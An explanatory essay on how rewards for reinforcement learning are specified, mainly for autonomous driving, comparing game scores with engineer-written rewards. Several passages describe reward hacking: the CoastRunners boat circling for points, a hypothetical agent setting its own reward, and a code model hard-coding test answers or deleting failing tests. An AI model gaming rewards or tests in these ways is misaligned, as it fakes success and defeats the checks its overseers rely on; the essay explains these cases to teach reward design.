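# Environment-provided and designer-specified rewards, with autonomous driving as the main case

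## Reward, return and the objective behind them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. Some tasks already have a reward built in, such as the result of a chess game or the score in a video game, and this is called an environment-provided reward. Driving has no adequate score of its own, so an engineer who wants to train a driving program this way has to write a reward or build a model that produces one. This is called a designer-specified reward, and how well the car drives depends on how well that reward matches what passengers, other road users and regulators want.

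### The parts of the problem

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish the agent, which makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. For a driving agent, the state might contain the position and speed of every nearby car, the lane markings and the colour of the traffic light. The action might be a steering angle and a pressure on the throttle or brake. The car the agent controls is called the ego vehicle.

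The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an exercise on driving, where the actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. They always place the computation of reward there, because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's control. In this formal sense, even a reward that an engineer wrote comes from the environment, so the textbook diagram alone does not distinguish a game's score from a driving engineer's formula.

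A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation. Formally it gives a probability for every possible action in every state. The reward function, written R(s, a, s′), takes a state, the action chosen there and the state that follows, and produces one number. A complete sequence of states and actions, such as one drive from start to finish, is a trajectory, usually written τ. Its return is the sum of its rewards:

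G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … up to the last step.

The same policy will produce different returns on different days, since traffic differs and the policy may choose partly at random. Training therefore aims at the expected return, J(π), which is the average of G over all the drives that policy π would produce. Nobody can observe J directly, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that one can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

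Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends. A drive does end, so Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of the definition of the task and treat it as part of the learning method, where it helps the algorithms work. Even with γ = 0.99, at ten steps a second, a 100-point bonus for arriving in two minutes is worth less than a thousandth of a point at departure.

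Training alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, does this in batches. It first runs the policy through many simulated drives. A second network, the critic, estimates the return expected from each state. If an action led to a higher return than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar states, and if it led to a lower return, less probable. It keeps each change small and then collects a fresh batch. The procedure contains no rule about slowing down before a pedestrian crossing. The policy learns to slow down more often if drives that include slowing down collect more reward on average, and to stop doing so if they collect less. Knox and colleagues point out that even a flawless optimiser is therefore only as good as the reward it maximises.

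### Three things that people call "the reward"

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use driving a car to an intended location as one example of a task. They distinguish among the reward that would encourage the task, the reward function that somebody implements, and the reward that the agent observes. These three can differ on an ordinary taxi ride.

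The true objective is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. In driving, they want a prompt arrival with nobody hurt, no law broken and no passenger feeling sick. The reward as written is code that might, for example, give one point for every 100 metres and subtract 20 for a collision. This code has no term for nausea, so a policy gains nothing under it by braking gently. The signal is the number the learner receives after the code runs on inputs from a simulator or sensors. If the ego vehicle scrapes a parked car's mirror and the collision detector misses it, the code receives "no collision" and subtracts nothing instead of the intended 20.

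These failures need different repairs. A better detector would fix the problem with the mirror, but fixing the problem with the passenger's stomach requires changing the formula. Reward misspecification is a difference between the true objective and the written reward that changes which behaviour is best. Everitt and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different problem, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the reward code or with the information that goes into it. They judged that the agents of their day mostly lacked the ability to do this seriously.

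An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), uses only two layers, a true reward and an observed reward, with a "corruption function" that maps the first to the second. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game found a loop that earned reward without bringing it closer to winning the race. In another, an agent hijacks its own reward channel. The same mathematics describes both, but the boat game awarded points as programmed and the points were a poor proxy for winning, whereas the hijacker breaks a link that had been working. The three-way split is more useful for someone fixing a driving reward because it distinguishes a bad formula from a bad measurement.

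### A reward ranks whole drives

Some differences between the objective and the reward formula do not matter. For example, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. The best policy depends on how the possible trajectories rank by return and, when outcomes are uncertain, on the relative sizes of the gaps between returns.

The same holds for engineers who never use the word reward. In motion planning and control theory, they write a cost function and look for the trajectory that minimises it. Knox and colleagues explain that a return is a cost multiplied by −1, so a cost of 15 is a return of −15, and minimising cost selects the same trajectory as maximising return. A badly weighted cost function therefore does the same damage as a badly weighted reward function. Utility theorists call the return "utility".

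This example also comes from Knox and colleagues, though the 1 km distance is added here. A car has 1 km to drive, and it either arrives, crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking place. Almost everyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second, and crashing last.

Under a hypothetical reward with three terms, the car gains 1 point per 100 metres, loses a fixed number of points in a collision, and loses points for every minute until the episode ends. At 30 km/h, the car either arrives after two minutes or crashes after one. If it never sets off, the episode ends at the twenty-minute time limit.

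| Collision penalty | Charge per minute | Arrival | Crash halfway | Never leaving | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | arrival, crash, parked |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | −15 | 0 | arrival, parked, crash |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | −17 | −40 | arrival, crash, parked |
| 20 | 30 | −50 | −45 | −600 | crash, arrival, parked |

With a collision penalty of 2, the five points for the first 500 metres outweigh the penalty, so a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues found the same ranking in most of the published driving rewards that they could score. Raising the collision penalty to 20 corrects the ranking, but adding a modest time penalty reverses it again, because the parked car accumulates that penalty until the time limit. Once the time penalty exceeds 25 points a minute, the crash scores highest of all outcomes, because it ends the drive a minute early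 and the time penalty it avoids is larger than the collision penalty and the lost progress combined.

A time charge of 30 points per minute looks absurd when the whole drive earns ten, but in heavy traffic a charge of 2 can also make crashing score higher than driving on. Suppose the car is halfway through its drive and a jam ahead will hold it for another thirteen minutes. Carrying on earns 5 points and loses 26, a net −21, while crashing immediately loses 20. Staying parked can also score highest if an energy charge of 6 points per minute of driving replaces the time charge. Arriving then scores −2, crashing −21 and staying parked 0. In each case the engineer changed one weight or small rule for a sensible reason, such as passengers in a hurry or the price of electricity. An extra term added only to speed up learning is a shaping reward, and the arithmetic is the same.

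An exercise in Sutton and Barto helps explain why a time penalty is risky. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies compare. They then ask what happens in a task that does end, such as running a maze. There the constant can matter a great deal, because trajectories of different lengths collect it a different number of times. A crash cuts the trajectory short, so the car collects the time penalty fewer times.

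Ranking the outcomes correctly does not determine which policies the reward favours, because a policy usually produces a mixture of outcomes. With the weights in the second row of the table, a policy that arrives on nine drives in ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−15) = 7.5. That is far above the parked car's zero, even though no taxi company would put such a car on the road.

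### How engineers train driving policies today

Most driving policies do not start from a reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which one network turns camera images into a planned path, and describes two stages of training. The first is imitation learning, in which engineers collect recordings of expert driving and adjust the network until its output is close to what the expert did in the same situation. As *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) observes, engineers then don't have to write a reward, and the network learns quickly from the available data.

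However, recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from errors, which is a well-known weakness of imitation. A policy that drifts slightly from the middle of the lane reaches a situation that its training data hardly covers, makes a larger error, and may leave the road. Yang and colleagues add that closeness to the human path is a crude measure of quality, because two planned paths can deviate from it equally even if one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking.

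This is why training has a second stage, for which reinforcement learning is one of several methods. The policy now acts, experiences the consequences of its own mistakes and receives reward for what happens. *OPTED* (2026), which proposes a less demanding alternative, states that reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and for a camera-based policy a simulator has to render new images at every step. Because the policy drives badly during much of this practice, it trains in simulation or on logged scenes, which are recordings of real traffic. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark based on logged scenes, has the policy plan once from recorded observations, then simulates the plan for a few seconds while the other traffic does not react to it. Its rule-based score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), often also serves as the training reward.

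Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used both stages in *CLEAR*. They first trained a vision-language model to imitate expert driving on about 3.1 million samples. They then ran it in 64 parallel copies of the driving simulator CARLA for 100 million samples, over roughly six days, and used PPO to learn small corrections to the model's proposed path and speed. The reward is progress along the route, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults, minus a penalty for a collision or running a red light, either of which also ends the episode. On a benchmark of 36 long routes, the share completed successfully rose from 0 to 25 per cent, and average route completion rose from 21 to 47 per cent. These gains are large, but they partly reflect what was rewarded, since route completion appears in both the reward and the test.

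From what they disclose, companies with cars on the road follow a similar path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company used to rely heavily on manual driving data and now also trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving.

A driving policy can be trained without first imitating human drivers, although starting with imitation is usual. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, trained a policy from random initial values. It used driving logs only to set up the scenes and navigation goals, and ran up to 196,608 simulated worlds at a time. The reward consists of penalties for serious events, a single bonus for reaching the goal, and at each step the product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, so a zero on any one score makes the product zero for that step.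 This policy receives exact positions instead of camera images, so the team then trained a camera-based planner to copy it. The planner reached 95.3 on the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. PDMS is a designer-specified score, and the planner had an advantage on it because the part that picks among candidate paths was trained on targets from the same Predictive Driver Model.

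## What makes a reward part of the environment

An environment-provided reward comes from a score or outcome that the task had before anyone trained an agent on it. A designer-specified reward is one that people write, or train a model to compute, in order to train an agent.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) make a similar distinction in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. They treat results in chess or Go and scores in Atari games as given, but say there is no obvious reward for a program that has to satisfy the people it deals with. There is also none for a task with several aims, such as saving energy, getting a lot of work done and responding quickly, because someone has to decide how to combine them into one number. Knox and colleagues add that writers on reinforcement learning often assume the reward is given and fixed, although in practice the correct reward is rarely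 clear.

Whether a reward is part of the environment does not depend on which software sends it to the agent. A driving simulator can come with a reward function, so that a researcher who downloads it receives a number after every step, as in a video game. That reward is still designer-specified if a programmer wrote it so that others could train driving agents.

### Three meanings of "extrinsic"

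Researchers also divide rewards into extrinsic and intrinsic. It is easy to mistake this for the same distinction, partly because "extrinsic" has three meanings.

The oldest distinction is from psychology, where a motive is extrinsic if it comes from a particular consequence of the behaviour, such as food, and intrinsic if the behaviour itself is the attraction. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces the term "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by Harlow about rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward.

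Singh and colleagues reject the common view that extrinsic reward comes from outside the organism and intrinsic reward from inside it. An animal's own body produces all of its reward signals, including the ones for food, and food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. Intrinsic reward can also involve objects in the outside world, such as the monkeys' puzzles.

In machine learning, an extrinsic reward usually represents success at the task. Zheng and colleagues call it "task-specifying". The program computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own learning or knowledge. For example, it may give the agent a bonus for reaching a state it has rarely visited. This encourages exploration, but the programmer ignores the bonus when judging how well the agent performs.

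The third meaning is "supplied with the environment". Zheng and colleagues also use the word this way when they define their symbols. This is harmless in their Atari experiments, where the score both comes with the game and represents success. The lecture slides *Reward Engineering* likewise describe external reward as coming from the environment and internal reward as created by the agent, but add that people may engineer either one.

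In driving, a reward can represent success without being part of the environment. *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with a baseline that earns 0.2 points for every step it survives and up to 0.8 more for speed. Those points reflect someone's idea of success on a motorway, so they are extrinsic in the usual machine-learning sense. But drivers on a motorway don't receive such points, so the reward didn't come with the environment. The same is true of the penalty for running a red light in *CLEAR*.

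| Reward | Stands for success at the task? | Existed before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a chess game | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty that an engineer writes for a collision | Yes | No |
| Bonus for reaching unfamiliar states | No | No |
| Points in a game where only winning counts | No | Yes |

The last row describes points that come with the game but serve only to aid learning. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes such a method by Jaderberg and colleagues, who built additional rewards from game points and tuned them with an evolutionary search. The paper calls these rewards intrinsic. Zheng and colleagues use the word just as broadly, for any learned reward they add to the task's own reward, whatever the program computes it from.

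### Why the agent must not control its reward

Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task. If the agent could control that computation, a driving policy might have an action, in addition to steering and braking, that set its own reward to 1,000. The policy with the highest return would choose that action at every step and would never learn to drive.

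The agent must still be able to influence its reward, or it would have nothing to learn. A car that brakes for a pedestrian avoids the collision penalty by changing what happens on the road, but it cannot change the size of the penalty. The agent may also know the reward formula. Sutton and Barto compare this with a person who knows how a Rubik's cube works and still cannot solve it. The reward code can even run on the same computer as the policy, inside the car, and still count as outside the agent, as long as the policy cannot rewrite it.

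By the same rule, even a bonus for curiosity is "part of the environment". Other formal work is also neutral about where rewards come from. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) leaves open whether the reward function is inside the agent or arrives as part of each observation. Whenever the paper refers to an environment, it assumes that someone has already chosen a reward function to go with it.

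*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on which goals a reward can express, introduces a designer who has a goal and sends the agent a learning signal that reflects it. The designer may observe things that the agent cannot. For example, a taxi company can read passengers' complaints the next morning, while the car's policy has only its sensors during the ride. Because the designer and agent are separate, the designer can evaluate the agent with a different number from the one used to train it.

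### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh and colleagues turned this possibility into a precise problem, which they call the optimal reward framework. They had evolution in mind, so they call the designer's measure of success a fitness function, F. It takes the agent's whole history, meaning everything that the agent observed and did over its lifetime, and produces one score. The agent learns from a reward function R, which the designer picks from a set of candidates. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

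R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that spends its lifetime learning from R, in an environment drawn at random from those where the designer wants it to do well. E is the average over environments and over chance events within each lifetime.

Finding R* takes two searches, one inside the other. During each lifetime, the agent searches for behaviour that collects as much R as possible. The designer compares lifetimes under different candidate rewards and keeps the one with the highest average F. F itself, given step by step as the agent achieves things, is one of the candidates, so R* can never do worse than F on average. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether it could do better.

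In one of their two experiments, the agent is a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at one of the three dead ends, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at one of the other two dead ends. F is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird builds a model of its world by counting what followed each action in each situation, and at every step it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under that model. Its weakness is that it treats its current observation as a complete description of its situation and keeps no record of which dead ends it has just checked.

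The researchers searched over rewards with two parts. The first rewards the bird for eating. The second rewards it for taking an action it has not taken recently in the same situation. Before weighting, the second part equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation, so it is 0 for an action repeated after one step and 0.9 after ten. The table gives averages over 200 randomly sampled environments.

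| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its whole life. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so the bird got stuck, and even random movement did far better. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on eating. This kept the bird moving systematically from corridor to corridor, and the smaller reward for eating made sure it ate the worm when it got there.

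Eating was exactly what the designer wanted, but rewarding only eating gave the worst of the three results because the bird has a poor memory. If it remembered which dead ends it had checked, it could plan a search, and a reward for eating would be enough. The extra reward makes up for only some of the missing memory. The best bird in the experiment took about 24 steps per worm, while a count of moves on the grid gives about nine for a bird that remembered its search perfectly.

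A short lifetime can have a similar effect, because an agent may run out of time before it learns the best behaviour. Singh and colleagues say that F would work perfectly well as the reward for an agent with a long enough life, a stable world, full information and a learning method that is sure to converge. The best R therefore differs from F because of the agent's limitations, and the best R for one agent may be a poor choice for another.

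They also conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic reward differ in degree. In animals, sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. Evolution could make both rewarding for the same reason, which is that animals with those rewards left more descendants.

Trying out whole lifetimes under each candidate reward worked in the tiny worm experiment but becomes impractical for larger problems. Zheng and colleagues therefore adjust the additional reward during training. Their method changes the policy to increase the sum of the task's reward and the additional reward, and changes the additional reward to increase the task's reward alone. They tested it on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and on simulated physical-control tasks. The method beat training on the task's reward alone in most cases.

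This line of research starts from a measure of success that somebody has already supplied. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) uses the extrinsic return over the agent's whole lifetime as F. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise starts from an original reward, which a teacher replaces with a new one so that the agent learns faster. An Atari game supplies such a measure, but for driving the designer would have to write F as well as the reward, and the framework includes no method for writing F.

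### Chess, money, racing and software

Even in chess, the programmer has to choose the reward values, because the rules define wins, draws and losses but don't assign them numbers. Programmers usually give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose the agent can take a certain draw or try an attack that wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. On the usual scale, the attack is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the agent does better to take the draw. On football's scale of 3, 1 and 0, the attack is worth 1.2 and the draw 1, so the agent does better to attack, even though both scales rank the three results correctly.

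Atari games keep a score, and Zheng and colleagues used the change in that score at each step as the extrinsic reward. They also trained a comparison agent that received the score plus a constant bonus for each step, to encourage it to stay alive longer. A single reward can therefore combine a part supplied by the game with a part written by the researchers.

Trading profit is environment-provided too, because an account has a balance whether a person or a program manages it. The trainer still has to choose the period over which to measure profit and decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, a strategy that gains €1 on most days but loses €200 on one random day in a hundred shows a profit in most months, but loses about €1 a day over the years.

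In motor racing, officials time the laps anyway, so lap time is also environment-provided. The car has the same pedals and steering wheel as one on a public road, but racing has an agreed measure of success. However, a car that crashes halfway round has no lap time, so the trainer has to decide what reward to give it. The trainer may also want the car undamaged, which lap time doesn't measure.

Unit tests for code that a language model writes are a borderline case. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. A company can give the model a reward of 1 when its code passes all the tests and 0 when it doesn't. This reward is environment-provided if the tests come from an existing software project, whose developers wrote them to catch their own mistakes, and designer-specified if the company wrote them to create training exercises. The test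 files could be identical in both cases.

Existing tests can still make a poor reward. Suppose the model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the only two tests use the lists [3, 1, 2] and [9, 4]. Code that recognises these two lists and returns stored answers will pass without being able to sort any others. Two tests may be enough for a developer who wants a working function and would never write such code, but they are much weaker as a training reward because stored answers earn the same 1 point as a real sorting function.

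If a model can edit the test files, an even easier option is to delete any test that fails. The reward then fails Sutton and Barto's requirement that it be beyond the agent's control. Better tests won't help until the trainer locks the files.

### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first-hand account of the boat race that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses as an example. Most CoastRunners players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that scoring highly would mean finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

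The agent they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than human players' and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

By the definitions above, the game's score was an environment-provided reward, although the game's developers had designed it. They chose where to put the targets and how soon they would reappear, presumably for players who wanted to win the race anyway. OpenAI wanted an agent that finished the course, but an agent could get a high score without finishing.

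The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes the case differently. It says that the researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, and that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting blocks along the track, which changed the best policy to going in circles. Readers could think that the researchers added the points, but OpenAI's own account makes clear that the points were the game's score. DeepMind's description does fit the role of the points, because if success means finishing the race, points for targets along the way are at best a guide towards it.

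OpenAI could also have rewarded the boat's finishing position. The environment would have provided that reward too, because a race has a finishing order whether or not anyone trains an agent on it. An environment can have several outcomes that would serve as a reward, and a trainer who picks one makes a design decision without writing a formula.

### Whether any reward is natural

Ye and colleagues write that rewards "occur naturally" in games but must be designed intentionally for real-world tasks. Chess best supports their claim. Checkmate wins the game by definition, so a program that keeps checkmating its opponents must be winning. The programmer does not have to ask players what they value or weigh one aim against another. An engineer who writes a driving reward has to do both and can make mistakes in either.

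One can reply that every reward in these examples has a human designer. People wrote the rules of chess, Atari's programmers decided how many points each event was worth, and the trainer chose to use those results and scores as rewards. On this view, an environment-provided reward differs from a designer-specified one only in who wrote it and for what purpose. CoastRunners supports this view, since the game's built-in score failed just as a badly written reward would have.

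Who wrote a score and why makes a practical difference, even though the reply is right about where these scores come from. Someone who uses an established score mainly has to check whether it measures what they want. Someone who writes a new reward also has to choose its terms and weights, and cannot learn from years of other people competing under the same rules. In sport, for example, officials can close a loophole after a competitor exploits it, but a newly written reward has not been tested this way.

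How much checking an existing score needs depends on what the trainer wants. The result of a chess game fully measures success if the trainer wants a program that wins. It is only a proxy if the trainer wants a program that teaches beginners by playing instructive games with them, because a program that beat every beginner in ten moves would get a perfect score. Road driving also produces candidate scores, such as taxi fares or the number of times a safety driver intervenes, and these need to be checked against what the trainer wants.

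## Why driving supplies no reward of its own

Driving produces many signals besides fares and interventions that could serve as rewards, and most of them exist whether or not anyone is training an agent. The argument against using them unchanged is that each covers only part of what people want from driving, they come in different units, the people affected disagree about how much each should count, and most arrive late or rarely. If so, someone has to choose among the signals, weigh them and fill the gaps, and the result is a designer-specified reward.

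| Signal | Unit | What it leaves out | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Yes or no | How the car drove on the way | At the end of the trip |
| Elapsed time | Minutes | Safety, comfort and the law | Continuously |
| Collisions | Number | Near misses, and how bad each crash was | Rarely |
| Fines | Money, licence points | Offences that nobody recorded | Days or weeks later |
| Fare | Money | People outside the car | At the end of the trip |
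| Passenger rating | Stars | People outside the car | After the trip, if at all |
| Safety driver's interventions | Number | Whatever that driver tolerates | At once, but only in test cars |

### Eight things to measure

Knox and colleagues name four challenges in writing a reward for driving. The first is that driving has many attributes, including progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car, from pedestrians to the climate. The designer has to express each as a number before combining them.

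Even progress is hard to measure well. An obvious formula rewards the car for the share of the route it has covered, so a complete trip adds up to 1. A taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off would both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer to use the second. The harm of being dropped short of a pharmacy also depends on whether the passenger wanted urgent medicine or a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information.

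The law penalizes bad driving with fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison time, but there is no obvious way to convert these into one another. Money could serve as a common unit for them and for everything else on the list, though someone would still have to choose the prices. Passengers' experience is even harder to account for. A driver who brakes later than a passenger would like may frighten the passenger for a second even though the car was never going to hit anything, and no crash record or fine will show it. A survey after every ride might catch this, but surveys are biased and people tire of them. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again, which is more reliable evidence but takes longer to collect.

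Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no industry-standard definition of safety, progress or comfort that a designer could use in a reward. The main comfort standard measures vibrations that reach the passenger's spine, and the result depends on the passenger's age, height and time in the seat. This makes it of little use for a robotaxi, which carries many different passengers a day and drives empty between them.

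### Whose interests count, and who checks

The second challenge is that many people have a stake in how the car drives. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. Its passenger is late for a train and wants it to take the next small gap. An approaching cyclist wants it to wait for a bigger one, and the driver behind wants it to get moving. Measuring the gap, even to the centimetre, doesn't determine whose wishes should count for more.

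The answer may also differ between cities, and between a private car and a taxi. According to Knox and colleagues, the designer could handle this by writing a separate reward for each context, or by writing a single reward and giving the policy information about the context it is driving in. Either way, someone has to decide the weights for each context first.

Their third challenge is that there is no accepted way to tell whether one reward is better than another. They found no research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of the people affected. Designers tend to train a policy, watch it drive, and consider whether the reward might have caused any behavior they dislike. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, likewise concluded that designs in this field, including rewards, come from trial and error without theoretical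 support, and that changing them can produce substantially different driving.

*CORAL* (2026) trains a simulated car through five stages of increasing difficulty. The safety part of its reward includes a base speed of 4.0 metres per second in the first stage, then 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5. The team had to choose these values because nothing on the road supplies them. They judged how well the car drove using seven further measures of navigation, safety, route-following and compliance with traffic rules.

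The last challenge is delay. Much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, and a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 18,000 in a half-hour trip, so it is hard to work out which of them deserve credit for the result. Designers are therefore tempted to add shaping rewards, such as one for staying near the middle of the lane. It is even harder to work out which decisions led to a crash, because crashes are so rare.

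Disagreement about how to weight the outcomes of driving is a more serious problem than delay or different units, because it would remain even if the car could measure everything perfectly and instantly. Delay alone would not make a reward inadequate, since programs learn chess from a result that arrives only at the end of the game. Different units would also be manageable if everyone accepted the same rates for converting between them.

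### Racing and profit

Racing, which has lap time as its agreed score, also has a way to weigh speed against misconduct. When a driver breaks a rule, the stewards can add five or ten seconds to that driver's time, so both are measured in seconds. Everyone who enters the race has accepted these penalties. Nobody has decided how many seconds of a commuter's time should count as equal to frightening a cyclist, and cyclists have not agreed to be part of any such trade.

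Even in racing, researchers may prefer a reward that arrives sooner than a lap time. Knox and colleagues describe work in which Jaritz and colleagues compared four rewards based on the car's speed in a racing video game. Some of these rewards also penalized the car for straying from the middle of the track. Jaritz and colleagues noted that the cars missed the best racing line partly because they kept to the middle. The designers therefore introduced this flaw by replacing lap time, which was a fine score, with a reward meant to make learning easier.

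A robotaxi company's profit looks more promising as a reward for driving on public roads, because it already combines fares, electricity, repairs and insurance in one unit. Knox and colleagues note that rewards in money are common for tasks such as stock trading, though they knew of no one who had trained a driving policy that way. They propose counting the change in profit for everyone affected by a drive, which can differ sharply from the company's profit.

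For example, a robotaxi might stop in a bus lane so that its passenger can get out at the door. The passenger saves a minute's walk, while a bus carrying 40 people waits 30 seconds. The bus passengers lose 20 minutes in total, but the company records only that its customer was satisfied.

Law and liability can turn some of this harm into a financial cost. Driving in the bus lane may bring a fine, and people injured in a crash can claim compensation. Claims contain information about safety. The UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research on 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than among human drivers generally. Waymo supplied the data. But people claim only when they have suffered a loss, know who caused it and think it worth pursuing, so the figures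 will rarely include a frightened cyclist.

Enforcement also has gaps. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an alleged traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Violations that no officer sees don't lead to a notice. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose for causing serious harm. If it can afford to compensate the victims of only two fatal crashes, it loses no more money from a tenth crash than from a third.

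Profit would be close to an adequate reward if the law charged the company the right amount for every harm. Legislators and courts would then have made most of the designer's decisions, including how much a life or a minute is worth.

### Rewarding only arrival

Another response is to reward only the result of the drive. Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021), in *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, gave a simulated car 1 point if it reached its goal before time ran out and nothing otherwise. They argued that detailed rewards introduce human bias and make the car imitate its designers' idea of driving.

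Although the reward was simple, the training was complicated. The goal started one metre away, then moved a metre further after each success, up to 100 metres, and a metre closer after each failure. To count as arriving, the car had to be within one metre of the goal and within 15 degrees of the road's direction. The team trained separate policies for going straight, turning left and turning right, and a navigation system switched between them.

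On unfamiliar roads, the car reached goals 100 metres away in 82 per cent of attempts and goals 300 metres away in 41 per cent. A slower version, which learned to interpret its map images before it learned to drive, reached 90 and 51 per cent. Both results are impressive for such a sparse signal, since no car had practised on goals beyond 100 metres. But success depended heavily on the additions. Without the conditions on position and direction, success at 100 metres fell to 11 per cent, and with the same time limit for every distance, it fell to zero.

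When the researchers chose the time limit, they also in effect chose the car's speed. A car has to average 9 km/h to cover 100 metres in the 40 seconds allowed. Going faster earned no extra reward, and the trained cars averaged 10.5 km/h.

The cars learned to cut the corner on bends, which broke driving rules. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an efficient technique that a reward for staying in the middle of the lane would have ruled out. They have a point when the road is empty, as it was in the simulation, but a car that cuts a corner in traffic may meet someone coming the other way. An arrival-only reward would give the same 1 point to a car that forced a cyclist off the road as to one that waited behind the cyclist. The designers could end the drive whenever the car endangers someone, but they would then have to define what counts as endangering someone.

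### Distance until the safety driver steps in

A person in the car can recognise danger without having to define it. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) relied on this in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, in what they describe as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. The return, which is the sum of these rewards, therefore measured how far the car travelled before the driver intervened.

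In "Learning to Drive in a Day", researchers trained a small two-seat electric car on 250 metres of private road, using one camera and a speed limit of 10 km/h. A car that only drove straight needed 11 interventions to cover the route. After 11 practice episodes, which took 15 minutes, the best version of the trained policy drove the whole route without an intervention. Nobody had to tell the car where the lane was or write a formula for good steering.

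Of the candidates, a human supervisor's takeovers come closest to a reward that driving itself provides. Driving instructors also watch and take over when they must, without designing a reward function. The signal was adequate, or nearly so, for a task as narrow as keeping to a lane at walking or jogging pace.

But the objective now depended on the safety driver's judgement. A nervous safety driver takes over when the wheels come near the edge of the lane, and a relaxed one waits until they cross it, so the two would train different policies. Kendall and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulation, where ending episodes more readily produced better driving. In the real car, the safety driver also decided which endings counted as failures, and could "undo" an episode that had ended for a reason other than bad driving, often because somebody else wanted to use the road.

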